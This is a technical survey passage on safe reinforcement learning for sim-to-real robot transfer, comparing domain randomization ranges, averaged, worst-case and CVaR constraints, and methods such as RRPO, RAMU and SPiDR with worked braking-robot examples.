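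The effect of a randomization range depends on how values are drawn from it as well as on its endpoints. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm with stiffness and damping values between 10 and 1,000. Drawing evenly from that interval puts 91% of the values above 100, while drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale puts only half there. Unsafe behavior at low damping would therefore count for much more in an average over logarithmic draws than in one over even draws.

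Parameters may also depend on each other. Static friction, which resists the start of a slide, can't be lower than dynamic friction, which acts during it. Jenelten and colleagues found that their simulation software drew both values independently and then lowered the dynamic value wherever it was too high. If the two ranges are identical, this leaves half of the simulated floors with exactly equal static and dynamic friction. The team changed the procedure to draw dynamic friction first and then static friction from the values above it.

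This correction would also change a safety constraint. The braking robot must stop within 2 metres but may overshoot in 10% of domains. If its wheels lock, only dynamic friction affects its stopping distance. With both friction ranges set from 0.3 to 0.9, the original procedure makes low dynamic friction more common, and the robot may drive at up to 3.60 m/s. The corrected procedure samples dynamic friction uniformly, which raises the permitted speed to 3.76 m/s. The simulated floors are more realistic, but at the higher speed the robot overshoots on every floor with dynamic friction below 0.36, instead of 0.33.

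Independent draws can also leave out situations that are common in practice. A four-legged robot such as the Go1 has twelve leg motors. Suppose training draws the strength of each one independently between 80% and 120% of normal. On a weak battery, all twelve might fall below 90% together. Each value is within its range, but independent draws produce such a robot only about once in 17 million domains, so any safety violations it commits have practically no effect on the average. An engineer could instead draw one battery level per episode and calculate all twelve strengths from it.

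### Widening a range in different directions

In the braking example, whether a wider range is more cautious depends on which end moves.

If training draws friction evenly between $a$ and $b$, the robot may overshoot on the slickest tenth of the floors, which are those with friction below

$$a+0.1\,(b-a)=0.9a+0.1b.$$

For each value in the range, the permitted speed is the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in time. The lower end of the range counts nine times as much as the upper end.

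| Friction range in training | Floors on which the robot overshoots | Permitted speed | Unsafe share of the original range | Stopping distance at friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Below 0.36 | 3.76 m/s | 10% | 2.4 m |
| 0.3 to 1.5 | Below 0.42 | 4.06 m/s | 20% | 2.8 m |
| 0.1 to 1.1 | Below 0.20 | 2.80 m/s | 0% | 1.3 m |

Extending the range upwards to 1.5 doubles its width and makes the robot more dangerous. The added floors are all easy to stop on, so slippery floors make up a smaller share of the range, and the robot can go faster while still overshooting on only a tenth of all floors. It now overshoots on twice as many of the original floors. An engineer who looks only at the average overshoot rate wouldn't notice, because it is 10% in both cases.

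Widening the friction range to between 0.1 and 1.1 has the opposite effect. The robot slows to 2.80 m/s and stops in time on every floor in the original range. If no floor has a friction below 0.3, this is slower than necessary, because 3.43 m/s is already safe at 0.3.

The shape of the distribution also matters. If friction follows a bell curve centered on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all draws still lie between 0.3 and 0.9. But very slippery floors are now rare, so the robot may drive at 4.30 m/s, and it overshoots on any floor with friction below 0.47.

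With a worst-case constraint over the stated friction range, extending the upper end would not change the permitted speed, because the slickest floor would still set the limit.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Some methods choose the ranges using recordings from the real robot instead of the engineer's judgement. *SimOpt* trains a policy on the current distribution of parameters, runs it on the robot and compares the recorded motion with simulated motion. It then shifts the distribution to bring the simulated motion closer to the recorded motion, and repeats the process.

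*DROPO* uses previously recorded data, so it doesn't have to run unfinished policies on the robot. It puts the simulator in each recorded state and applies the recorded action under many parameter values to see where the simulated robot ends up. It then chooses the parameter distribution that makes the recorded next states most probable.

Both methods choose ranges by how well simulated motion matches real motion, not by constraint cost. A better match should reduce the sim-to-real gap, which helps with safety, but this kind of fit weights errors on an open floor the same as errors beside a staircase.

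The recordings may also contain no information about the hazard. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the braking robot can decelerate at no more than 2.94 m/s². If it always brakes more gently than that during data collection, it never slides, and it moves the same way on every floor with a coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9. No fitting method can then recover the coefficient from the recordings. To measure it, the robot has to brake hard enough to slide, preferably in an empty hall.

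A range that fits the data well can also be too narrow. Suppose the engineer does brake hard, but only in one warehouse, and the method gives a friction range of 0.5 to 0.6. With the 10% allowance, the robot may drive at 4.47 m/s. That speed is fine on this floor, but if polishing lowers the friction to 0.3, the robot needs 3.4 metres to stop.

### Letting performance set the ranges

Other methods change the ranges according to how the policy behaves in simulation. In 2019, OpenAI introduced *automatic domain randomization* while training a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to one end of its range and measures the policy's average performance. It moves that end outwards if performance is above an upper threshold and inwards if performance is below a lower one. The policy therefore trains on harder domains as it improves.

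Task performance determines when a range widens. If a robot hand can turn the cube while overloading a finger joint, the range widens just as it would if the hand turned the cube gently.

Counting violations as failures does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the braking robot trains under its averaged constraint, and the program counts a run as successful if the robot stops within 2 metres. The constraint allows the policy to fail on 10% of floors, and these are the slickest ones, so it always fails at the lower end of the friction range and always succeeds at the upper end. The program then raises both ends by, say, 0.05. The policy trains on the new range, drives faster and fails at the new lower end too. After four rounds, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.1 and the permitted speed is 4.69 m/s. The robot now overshoots on 43% of the floors it originally trained for, while its average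 failure rate in training is still 10%.

This loop is hypothetical, and OpenAI did not report it. An engineer could prevent it by not letting the program raise the lower end of the range. But it shows that an averaged constraint and an automatic range can undermine each other, because the policy concentrates its violations in the hardest domains and the program then removes those domains.

*Active Domain Randomization* keeps the outer limits of the ranges fixed and changes how often training samples each part. It runs the policy in a reference simulator and a randomized one, and trains a classifier to tell recordings of the two runs apart. A second learning algorithm searches for parameter values that make the recordings easy to distinguish, and training uses those values more often.

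In the braking example this would probably help. At 3.76 m/s, the robot stops in 1.2 metres on a reference floor with friction 0.6, in 0.8 metres at friction 0.9 and in 2.4 metres at friction 0.3. The slickest floors differ most from the reference, so they should appear more often. If half of all draws come from floors between 0.3 and 0.4 and the rest are spread evenly up to 0.9, the permitted speed falls to 3.54 m/s. But the classifier detects conspicuous differences, which aren't necessarily the unsafe ones. For example, a robot that gets stuck is easy to distinguish from one that drives, but it may be safe.

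*DORAEMON* maximizes the *entropy* of the training distribution while keeping the success rate above a chosen level. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a uniform distribution over one parameter it grows with the width of the range. The method repeatedly trains the policy, estimates how often it succeeds in different domains, and spreads the distribution as far as the required success rate and a limit on the change per step allow.

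The success rate is itself an average over domains, so a requirement of 90% allows the policy to fail every time in a tenth of them. Suppose success means that the braking robot stops in time, the required rate is 90%, and friction may not exceed 1.5. If the robot brakes from 3.76 m/s, the widest evenly sampled range that meets the requirement is 0.23 to 1.5. This is more than twice as wide as the original range, and most of the added width comes from floors where stopping was never difficult. The averaged constraint still permits 3.76 m/s on the wider range, although the robot overshoots on every floor with friction below 0.36.

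None of these five methods uses a separate constraint cost to set its ranges. An engineer could add safety to the last one by counting a run as successful only if its cost is within budget. This would limit the share of runs that exceed the budget, which is closer to a per-run constraint, but all the violations could still occur in a few kinds of domain.

### Two methods with "safe" in the title

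Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, address the question of when to stop widening. Their method, UARL, needs a small set of recordings from the target robot and uses several *critics*, networks that estimate how much reward the policy will collect from a given state and action. It proceeds as follows:

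1. Collect data in the normal simulator, then randomize one parameter slightly and collect more.
2. Train the policy. At the same time, train the critics to make accurate predictions on the normal data, with an extra term that pushes their predictions apart on the randomized data.
3. Measure how much the critics disagree about the recordings from the target robot.
4. If they disagree by less than a threshold, deploy the policy. If they disagree by more, treat the randomized data as normal, widen the range and train again.

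Strong disagreement among the critics suggests that the target robot behaves unlike anything they have learned to predict. UARL therefore lets an engineer test coverage without first trying the policy on the robot. Danesh and colleagues add that if the disagreement never falls below the threshold, the engineer should stop and re-examine the randomization or the recordings.

But the critics estimate reward, so they may all predict nearly the same high reward for a policy that exceeds its safety budget, and the method would approve that policy for deployment. Critics of constraint cost would solve only part of the problem, because they could all estimate a cost of 60 when the budget is 25. A safety test would have to check both that the estimates agree and that they are within the budget.

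Josifovski and colleagues use constraint cost to update the policy during training, but not to choose the ranges, which they set by hand and keep fixed. Their KUKA robot arm has to reach and hold a target without turning a joint past its safety limit. An episode ends when a joint reaches the limit, and its cost is then the remaining distance to the target times the remaining time. They made the ranges wide partly because they wanted the policy to meet unsafe states during training.

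The policy then continues to learn on the real arm, or on a realistic simulation of it, with the cost limit cut to a tenth of the original. This is a sensible way to correct for ranges that were too wide, since the robot can adapt to its actual stiffness and damping. But the robot also has to explore after deployment, so its safety no longer depends only on training in simulation.

### What happened when researchers widened the ranges

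In the throttle experiment by As and colleagues, the simulated race car exceeded its cost budget with all four ranges: 0.4 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.9.

All four ranges have the same centre, so each step added slow cars as well as fast ones. Collisions count for less at low speed, so the slow cars may have lowered the average and left more of the budget for the fast ones, as the grippy floors did for the braking robot. A range extended only upwards, from 0.4 to 0.9, would have tested this, but it wasn't among the four.

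As and colleagues conclude that larger ranges may improve safety in some problems, but that pessimism is necessary when safety must be ensured. A single experiment can't establish that pessimism is necessary, but this one does show that an engineer can't rely on a wider range to make a policy safe.

### Why width cannot supply missing physics

The race car's training simulator doesn't model tyre forces, so changing the throttle parameter or the axle distance can't make the simulated car slide. A wider range adds possible parameter values without changing the simulator's equations.

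The same problem arises with motors. The torque an electric motor can deliver usually falls as it turns faster, and Lee recommends including this limit in the simulator. If a motor can deliver 10 newton-metres at standstill, falling linearly to zero at 20 radians per second, it can deliver 2.5 newton-metres at 15 radians per second. A simulator that assumes a constant 10 newton-metres and randomizes strength by 20% either way gives its motors between 8 and 12 newton-metres at any speed, a range that excludes the real value of 2.5.

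It is better to add the torque limit to the simulator and randomize its two constants than to extend the range down to a quarter of normal strength. The extended range would include the value of 2.5, but a simulated motor that is this weak at high speed is also this weak at standstill, where the real motor has its full strength. The policy would have to learn to control a robot that may be unable to hold itself up, and it would still never train on a motor that is strong when slow and weak when fast.

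A wider range can still help indirectly. If the training cars vary enough, the policy may learn to keep more distance from every obstacle, which may also leave enough room for a slide. But this depends on luck, because training provides no information about how far a sliding car travels.

### Broader coverage and return

Training on broader parameter ranges may not help, even when the simulator contains the right physics. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, July 2026) compared five levels of randomization on 18 simulated control tasks, using three learning algorithms: PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the robot's dynamics and plans with it. Training used either the normal parameter values or values drawn from narrow, moderate, broad or extensive ranges.

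The researchers tested each policy in two sets of 15 environments, with ten episodes in each. One set used values close to normal. The other used values further away, such as a mass 15% to 30% above or below normal. These values were outside the narrow training ranges but inside the broad and extensive ones.

Widening the randomization range did not steadily improve performance. In tests close to normal values, narrow randomization often did better than none, but broader ranges sometimes lost part of the gain. In tests further from normal values, the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat the narrow or moderate ones, even though they covered the test environments. On a task in which a robot finger spins an object, narrow randomization did well even on values that were not used in training. Results differed on other tasks, and no algorithm was consistently better suited to randomization.

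Hamed and colleagues suggest that broader ranges make learning harder and leave less experience of any one region. Their own ranges show how quickly that experience decreases as the ranges widen. All values below are multiples of the normal value.

| Parameter | Narrow range | Extensive range | Narrow range as a share of the extensive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.50 to 1.80 | 23% |
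| Joint damping | 0.70 to 1.50 | 0.30 to 3.00 | 30% |
| Motor strength | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.50 to 1.60 | 27% |
| Friction | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.30 to 2.00 | 35% |
| Link length | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 25% |

Each narrow range covers roughly a quarter to a third of the corresponding extensive range. But if the program draws all five parameters independently, only 0.16% of the extensive domains fall within all five narrow ranges, so about one training domain in 600 has a robot close to normal.

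This dilution also weakens the guarantee from an averaged constraint. Markov's inequality puts an upper limit on the real robot's cost, and that limit rises as fewer draws land close to the robot. If the close domains are those within the narrow ranges, and differences among them are ignored, the limit equals the budget under narrow training and about 600 times the budget under extensive training. The actual cost would probably be far below that higher limit, but the constraint no longer rules out costs up to it.

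The study measured return, the total reward in an episode, but did not include a constraint cost, so its results don't show whether broader ranges make a robot more or less safe. A policy trained on broader ranges might get a lower return because it moves more carefully, which would also lower its constraint cost, or because it is a worse policy, with a higher constraint cost.

Hamed and colleagues also selected the best training run for each transfer result. This is reasonable for a study of what an algorithm can achieve, but the results don't show how often training produces a bad policy. If unsafe behaviour earns reward, choosing the run with the highest return can select the policy with the most violations.

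Safety results are also hard to compare between papers that use different ranges. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses the same PointGoal2 navigation task as As and colleagues but trains on substantially wider ranges, and it describes theirs as "very limited". If a policy from one paper stays within budget and a policy from the other doesn't, the difference may be due to the ranges and not the learning method.

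## Worst-case and tail-risk constraints

A worst-case constraint requires the policy to stay within its cost budget in every model of the robot that the engineer considers possible, however rare. Unlike an averaged constraint, it doesn't depend on how often training draws each domain. A milder option is to limit the average cost over the worst models, such as the worst tenth.

### The robust constrained problem

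Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, combined the constrained Markov decision process with an older theory of decisions under uncertain transition probabilities. In the resulting *robust CMDP*, an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition rules replaces the single rule $p$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi)\le d.$$

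A policy that meets this constraint has an expected cost of at most $d$ on any robot whose transition rule is in $\mathcal{P}$, though the cost of a single run can still exceed $d$.

With ten simulators, $\mathcal{P}$ can be a list of ten rules. The engineer can check a finished policy by running it in each simulator and taking the highest cost. Finding a good policy is harder, because *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a finite list of models, finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard. Unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. The proof covers policies without memory, and because it concerns the hardest cases, an ordinary robot task may be much easier.

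### Rectangularity

Most of the theory therefore uses sets with a convenient structure. A set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if it contains every combination of the transitions allowed for each state and action. One can picture an opponent who picks the most harmful transition in one situation without being bound by earlier picks in others. The worst-case cost $V_C$ from a state $s$ then follows a simple recursion:

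$$V_C(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_C(s')\big]\Big].$$

If transitions can vary independently across states and actions, an algorithm can solve for the worst transition at each state and action separately. Without some structure of this kind, even computing the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard in general.

The recursion adds caution because a real robot usually keeps the same mass and motors for a whole run. Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then turn sharply. On a slippery floor, it slides back down the ramp in 20% of runs but turns safely. On a high-grip floor, it climbs safely but tips over in the turn in 20% of runs. Each accident costs 1, and the budget is 0.25. The expected cost is 0.2 on either floor, so the policy meets a worst-case constraint over the two. A rectangular set also contains a floor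 that is slippery on the ramp and high-grip in the turn. This raises the worst-case cost to 0.4, which is over budget, so the engineer has to reject the policy.

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) note in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the opponent gains nothing by changing the transition rule between visits to the same state. But a robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and speeds, so in practice the worst model can be different at every step.

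This extra caution can be useful when conditions change during a run. A warehouse floor may be wet in one place and dry in another, and a battery weakens with use. The caution is wasted on quantities that stay constant, such as the length of a leg.

Researchers have proposed looser structures. In an *s-rectangular* set, the opponent picks transitions separately for each state but not for each action. In an *r-rectangular* set, every transition is a known mixture of $r$ uncertain distributions, so the same few unknowns affect the whole problem, which is closer to the case of a robot with one unknown mass. But *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that computing a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard for general r-rectangular sets, even with $r=1$. Suitable extra assumptions make the computation tractable and allow one to rewrite the problem as an (s,a)-rectangular one with additional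 states.

### Two worst models at once

The environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. For example, a delivery robot may be slowest on thick carpet but most dangerous on wet tiles. In an ordinary constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the Lagrangian method scores a policy by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, both measured in the same environment. In the robust version, the reward comes from the carpet and the cost from the tiles, so no single environment produces the combined score, and the Lagrangian method can fail.

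A primal-dual method can fail even if it finds the best policy for every multiplier. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The first state gives a task reward of 1 at each step, and the second gives a safety reward of 1. The constraint sets a minimum for the total safety reward. In the first state, one action always keeps the agent there, and the other keeps it there with an uncertain probability $p$. From the second state, the agent always returns to the first.

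Let $p$ lie between 0.25 and 0.75, with a discount factor of 0.5. The worst value for task reward is 0.25, because the agent then leaves the first state more often. The worst value for safety reward is 0.75. (The paper illustrates its result with a required safety reward of 1, which no policy can guarantee, since the most that any can guarantee is 0.22. Its formulas do show the problem for lower requirements.) If the requirement is 0.1, the policies compare as follows:

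| How often the agent takes the uncertain action | Guaranteed task reward | Guaranteed safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 0 |
| 42% of the time | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Always | 1.45 | 0.22 |

The middle policy is the right answer, but for any fixed multiplier, either "never" or "always" has the highest combined score. As the multiplier rises and falls, the method jumps between a policy that violates the constraint and one that is more conservative than necessary. If $p$ were known, all the policies would tie at one particular multiplier, so the middle policy would at least be among the solutions.

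The other failure is that gradient-based training can get stuck. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two models, one worst for the main objective and the other worst for the constraint. At a certain poor policy, shifting probability towards a better action improves the objective in the first model but worsens the constraint in the second. When the algorithm adds the two gradients, the sum is the same for every action. Because the action probabilities must add up to one, raising them all equally changes nothing, and training stops.

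In a slightly altered version, the poor policy is a true local optimum that attracts nearby policies. Its combined score is worse than the best possible score by at least $3\gamma/16$ of the largest possible discounted cost, or about 17% for $\gamma=0.9$. This can happen even when the multiplier has the value that solves the Lagrangian problem.

Their remedy is never to add the two gradients. They state the main objective as a cost to minimize, and the algorithm has two loops:

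1. Guess a target $b_0$ for the objective cost.
2. Search for the policy with the smallest worst excess, where the excesses are the objective cost minus $b_0$ and each constraint cost minus its budget. Each update follows the gradient of whichever excess is currently largest.
3. If the search finds a policy with no excess above zero, lower the target. Otherwise raise it. Halve the remaining interval each time.

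In small random problems with five constraints, this algorithm quickly found policies that met all the constraints at a low objective cost. The Lagrangian versions failed to find such policies in some settings.

The paper originally included a proof that the inner search always succeeds, but an erratum withdraws it. The reformulation with a target is still valid. The search in step 2 can get stuck for another reason, which Kitamura and colleagues (2026) demonstrate with an example that has three states, two models and a single cost. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it makes it worse in one of the two models and so raises its worst-case cost, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. They also prove that, even with (s,a)-rectangular transitions, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets a set of robust constraints.

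Gradient methods find a nearly optimal policy for a single worst-case objective under certain conditions. One of these is that each policy has only one worst transition rule. An engineer can create this condition by penalizing the adversary that chooses the transition rule for moving far from the nominal model, but this weakens the guarantee against distant models.

### What the algorithms do and guarantee

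Russel and colleagues build their uncertainty set from data. For each state and action, they estimate the transition probabilities from $n$ observed transitions and include every distribution whose probabilities differ from the estimate by at most

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

in total. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true probabilities lie outside the set somewhere. For 20 states, 5 actions, 100 observations of each pair and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.66, so the opponent may redirect a third of the probability of every transition. With 10,000 observations of each pair, that share falls to about 3%. (The paper calls $\delta$ the confidence level and sets it to 0.9 in its test. In the printed formula, that would give only 10% confidence.)

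The algorithm runs the policy with worst-case transitions and applies a Lagrangian update. For simplicity, it uses one worst-case model to evaluate both the task objective and the constraint cost, and the printed version picks the model that is worst for the task objective. The measured constraint cost may then be lower than the true worst case, which undermines the safety guarantee. The only test is an inventory problem, in which a shop orders stock to meet random demand. The paper plots returns but doesn't report how often the policy violates the constraint.

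*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to simulated robots. The robot acts only in the normal simulator. After each action, the program also calculates where the same action would have led in altered simulators, for instance with a heavier pole. It estimates future reward from the next state with the lowest expected reward, and future cost from the one with the highest expected cost. The full method, R3C, uses the worst case for both, while a variant called RC uses it only for cost.

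They prove that these estimates converge for a fixed policy, but not that training finds a policy that meets the constraint. The program also receives only single steps from the altered simulators, never whole runs, so it can't directly measure a policy's cost in them.

The tests covered six tasks, each with three training values for one parameter and nine or ten new values for testing. *Overshoot* is the amount by which average cost exceeds its limit, or zero if the cost is within the limit.

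| Learning algorithm | Constraint handling | Average return | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | Ordinary | 673 | 0.18 |
| D4PG | RC | 684 | 0.11 |
| D4PG | R3C | 734 | 0.10 |
| DMPO | Ordinary | 599 | 0.19 |
| DMPO | RC | 674 | 0.12 |
| DMPO | R3C | 752 | 0.10 |

R3C nearly halved the overshoot and also earned more reward in the altered environments. But an overshoot of 0.10 is not small when the limit was 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks. One reason for the overshoot is that 39 of the 55 test values lay outside the range of the training values. The walker, for example, trained with torso lengths from 0.30 to 0.34 and was tested with lengths from 0.42 to 0.57. The results therefore show that worst-case training can help somewhat outside the set of environments it trains on, where no guarantee applies, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works inside that set.

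Wang and colleagues object that both earlier methods evaluate a policy robustly but then improve it with an ordinary update, which may not make it better. Their algorithm instead follows the gradient of the robust Lagrangian. They work it out for the *δ-contamination* set, in which each transition follows the normal model with probability $1-\delta$ and may otherwise lead anywhere. This set is easy to compute with, but it is a strange model of a robot, because with $\delta=0.2$ the opponent has an 89% chance of being able to move the robot to the worst possible state at least once in ten steps.

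Under smoothness assumptions, the algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point, where further updates change little, but this may not be the best policy. The policy exceeds its worst-case limit by at most $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen accuracy, as long as the multiplier stays below a preset cap. The cap is derived by assuming that some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin. The method met the worst-case constraint in three kinds of small test problem, including a grid with holes and a taxi on a five-by-five map. A version of the earlier approach also met it but earned less reward, and ordinary constrained training did not meet it. Most of the constraint signals were random numbers that didn't represent physical hazards, so the experiments test the optimization more than safety.

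*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, ICLR 2025) first trains an agent to be robust in a controlled environment, where safety violations do no harm. The agent then moves to an environment with different dynamics, including those relevant to safety. The proof that the transfer is safe depends on assumptions about the new environment. In the paper's tests, the policies were robust to changed dynamics and stayed safe after the transfer.

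Multipliers can fail in robust problems, so Ma and colleagues drop them. Their Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) extends CRPO, which lowers cost when the policy is over budget and otherwise raises reward. RRPO uses worst-case values to choose between these two updates. It also stores the best guaranteed reward of any acceptable policy so far and tries to recover that level if a later update falls below it.

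After $T$ updates, the guarantee allows a constraint violation of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to the diameter $c$ of the uncertainty set. The diameter is the largest difference between any two models' probabilities for the same state and action. More training shrinks the first term but not the second, so the guarantee is weakest when the engineer is most uncertain about the robot. The authors added the second term after a reader found an error during public review. They write that ordinary CRPO should satisfy a bound of the same form, so the theory alone doesn't show that RRPO is safer. The proof also assumes accurate estimates of worst-case values and a minimum probability of visiting every state.

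In the grid experiment, a short path to the target runs past dangerous squares, and a longer path avoids them. The agent never slipped during training, but during testing it sometimes moved in an unintended direction. RRPO learned the longer path, and CRPO learned the shorter one.

### Limiting the worst tenth

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at a level of 10% is the average loss over the worst tenth of cases. At 100% it is the ordinary average, and as the level approaches zero it approaches the worst case.

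Consider again the two sets of ten equally likely domains that both average 25:

| Costs in the ten domains | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 10, one at 160 | 160 | 85 | 40 | 25 |
| Nine at 27, one at 7 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 25 |

With a budget of 30, both policies satisfy the averaged constraint, but only the second satisfies the CVaR constraint at each of the three tail levels in the table; the first violates it at all three. With a budget of 25, both policies violate the CVaR constraint at all three levels.

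A CVaR constraint also limits the share of domains that exceed the budget. If 10% of domains or more exceeded it, the average over the worst tenth would exceed it too. A policy that meets the constraint at the 10% level therefore exceeds the budget in fewer than 10% of domains. With ten equally likely domains, none can exceed it, so the constraint is the same as the worst-case one.

The level determines how far a policy can concentrate its cost. In the earlier example with square roots, nine domains gave a reward of at most $\sqrt{c}$ at cost $c$ and the tenth gave $4\sqrt{c}$. With a budget of 25, the best policies are:

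| Constraint | Cost in each of the nine domains | Cost in the tenth | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 160 | 7.9 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 17.5 | 55.2 | 6.7 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 25 | 25 | 6.5 |

#### From EPOpt to a safety constraint

The best-known use of CVaR with randomized simulators concerns reward. *EPOpt*, by Rajeswaran and colleagues (2017), draws many simulators, runs an episode in each and ranks the episodes by reward. It updates the policy using only the worst fraction, such as a tenth, so the policy learns mostly from simulators in which it does badly.

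Ranking domains by reward doesn't make a policy safe, so a safety constraint has to rank them by cost. In the square-root example with an averaged constraint, the policy earns a reward of about 51 in the dangerous tenth domain and about 3 in each of the others. EPOpt would discard the dangerous domain because the reward there is so high.

A policy can stay within budget on the worst tenth of domains but exceed it on the worst tenth of episodes. The slower parcel robot bumps the shelf in 1% of episodes on each of nine floors and in 8% on the slickest. The slickest floor is the worst tenth of domains, and its expected cost of 0.08 is within the budget of 0.1. Across all floors, 1.7% of episodes include a bump. These all fall in the worst tenth of episodes, whose average cost is therefore 0.17, over budget. Ranking episodes requires fewer episodes than ranking domains, which takes several in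 each domain, but it mixes bad luck in an ordinary domain with a domain that is always dangerous.

Tail estimates use little of the data. If conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst tenth of episodes, only ten episodes in a batch of 100 determine it. CVaR also still depends on the randomization ranges, because adding enough easy domains brings some of them into the worst tenth.

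### RAMU's risk measure at each step

RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman, trains in a single environment and creates altered versions of each recorded movement. If a robot's joint moved by 10 degrees, for example, RAMU might also use movements of 9 and 11 degrees. A neural network estimates the future cost from each altered next state. A *risk measure* then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the higher ones. For reward, it gives more weight to the lower estimates.

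Suppose five equally likely altered states have future costs of 10, 12, 14, 20 and 44. Their plain average is 20. CVaR at the 40% level averages the worst two, which gives 32. (CVaR is one of a family of risk measures that the method allows.)

A worst-case calculation gives the same number. Each of the five states starts with a weight of 0.2. An opponent can change the weights, provided they still add up to one and none grows by more than a factor of $1/0.4=2.5$. The opponent does best by putting a weight of 0.5 on each of the two highest costs, and the average is again 32. Queeney and Benosman prove this equivalence in general for their class of risk measures. A policy that is risk-averse in this sense solves a *distributionally robust* problem, in which the opponent picks a distribution over models from a limited set, rather than a single model. In practice, the program only has to sort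 and weight a few numbers, without training a second policy as an adversary.

RAMU applies the risk measure at every step, so the opponent can also change the weights at every step, as in a rectangular set. If the errors were independent, the chance of drawing one of the worst two outcomes ten times in a row would be about one in 10,000, so the method would be guarding against very unlikely runs. But if the real robot has a longer torso than the simulated one, the errors may be harmful at every step, which would justify the caution.

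The adversary can only reweight outcomes that the randomization produces. If every simulated error is within 10% of the observed movement but the real joint sometimes sticks completely, sticking has zero weight. Multiplying that weight by 2.5, or by the factor for any other risk level, still gives zero.

### When the real robot is outside the set

Each guarantee covers a particular set of models, or a set of distributions over models. A robot outside that set may exceed the budget, as the braking robot did on oil, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much.

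The two-position example by As and colleagues shows the effect of the choice of set. The budget is 5.4, and in simulation the robot's two actions lead to the costly position with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The engineer can allow for an error of up to 0.1 in just these two probabilities or in every transition probability, including those for positions that the real robot never leaves.

| Uncertainty set | Highest cost of the first action | Highest cost of the second action |
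|---|---|---|
| The simulator alone | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Error of up to 0.1 in the first transition | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Error of up to 0.1 in every transition | 7.6 | 7.1 |

With the first set, training picks the first action, whose real cost is 6.3. With the second set, it picks the second action, whose real cost is exactly 5.4. This is within the budget because the set contains the real system. If the true error were 0.15, just outside the set, the cost would be 5.85, or 8% over budget. The third set also contains the real system, but it includes models in which a robot in the safe position has a 10% chance of moving to the costly one at every step. Neither action, nor any random mixture of the two, meets the budget in all of these models, so the robust problem has no solution, even though the second action is safe on the real system.

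## Penalizing states where simulators disagree

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) keeps ordinary domain randomization and its averaged constraint but adds a *disagreement penalty*. This is an extra constraint cost that applies wherever the randomized simulators predict different next states for the same action. Its developers, As and colleagues, wanted a method that engineers could add to their existing training code, which is harder with most worst-case methods.

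### The algorithm

As usual, the program draws a batch of domains and runs the policy in each. At every step it then does four things:

1. *Act.* The policy chooses an action, and the domain's own simulator produces the next state, reward and cost.
2. *Query.* The program gives the same state and action to $n$ other simulators, with parameters drawn from the same ranges, and each predicts a next state.
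3. *Measure.* It calculates the variance of these predictions for each component of the state and adds up the variances.
4. *Charge.* It multiplies the sum by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the cost.

The run continues from the first simulator's next state, and the program discards the other predictions. Any CMDP method can then train on the new cost $\tilde c$ with the original budget:

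$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state that simulator $i$ predicts. The weight $\lambda$ is a constant that the engineer sets before training, not the Lagrange multiplier of earlier sections.

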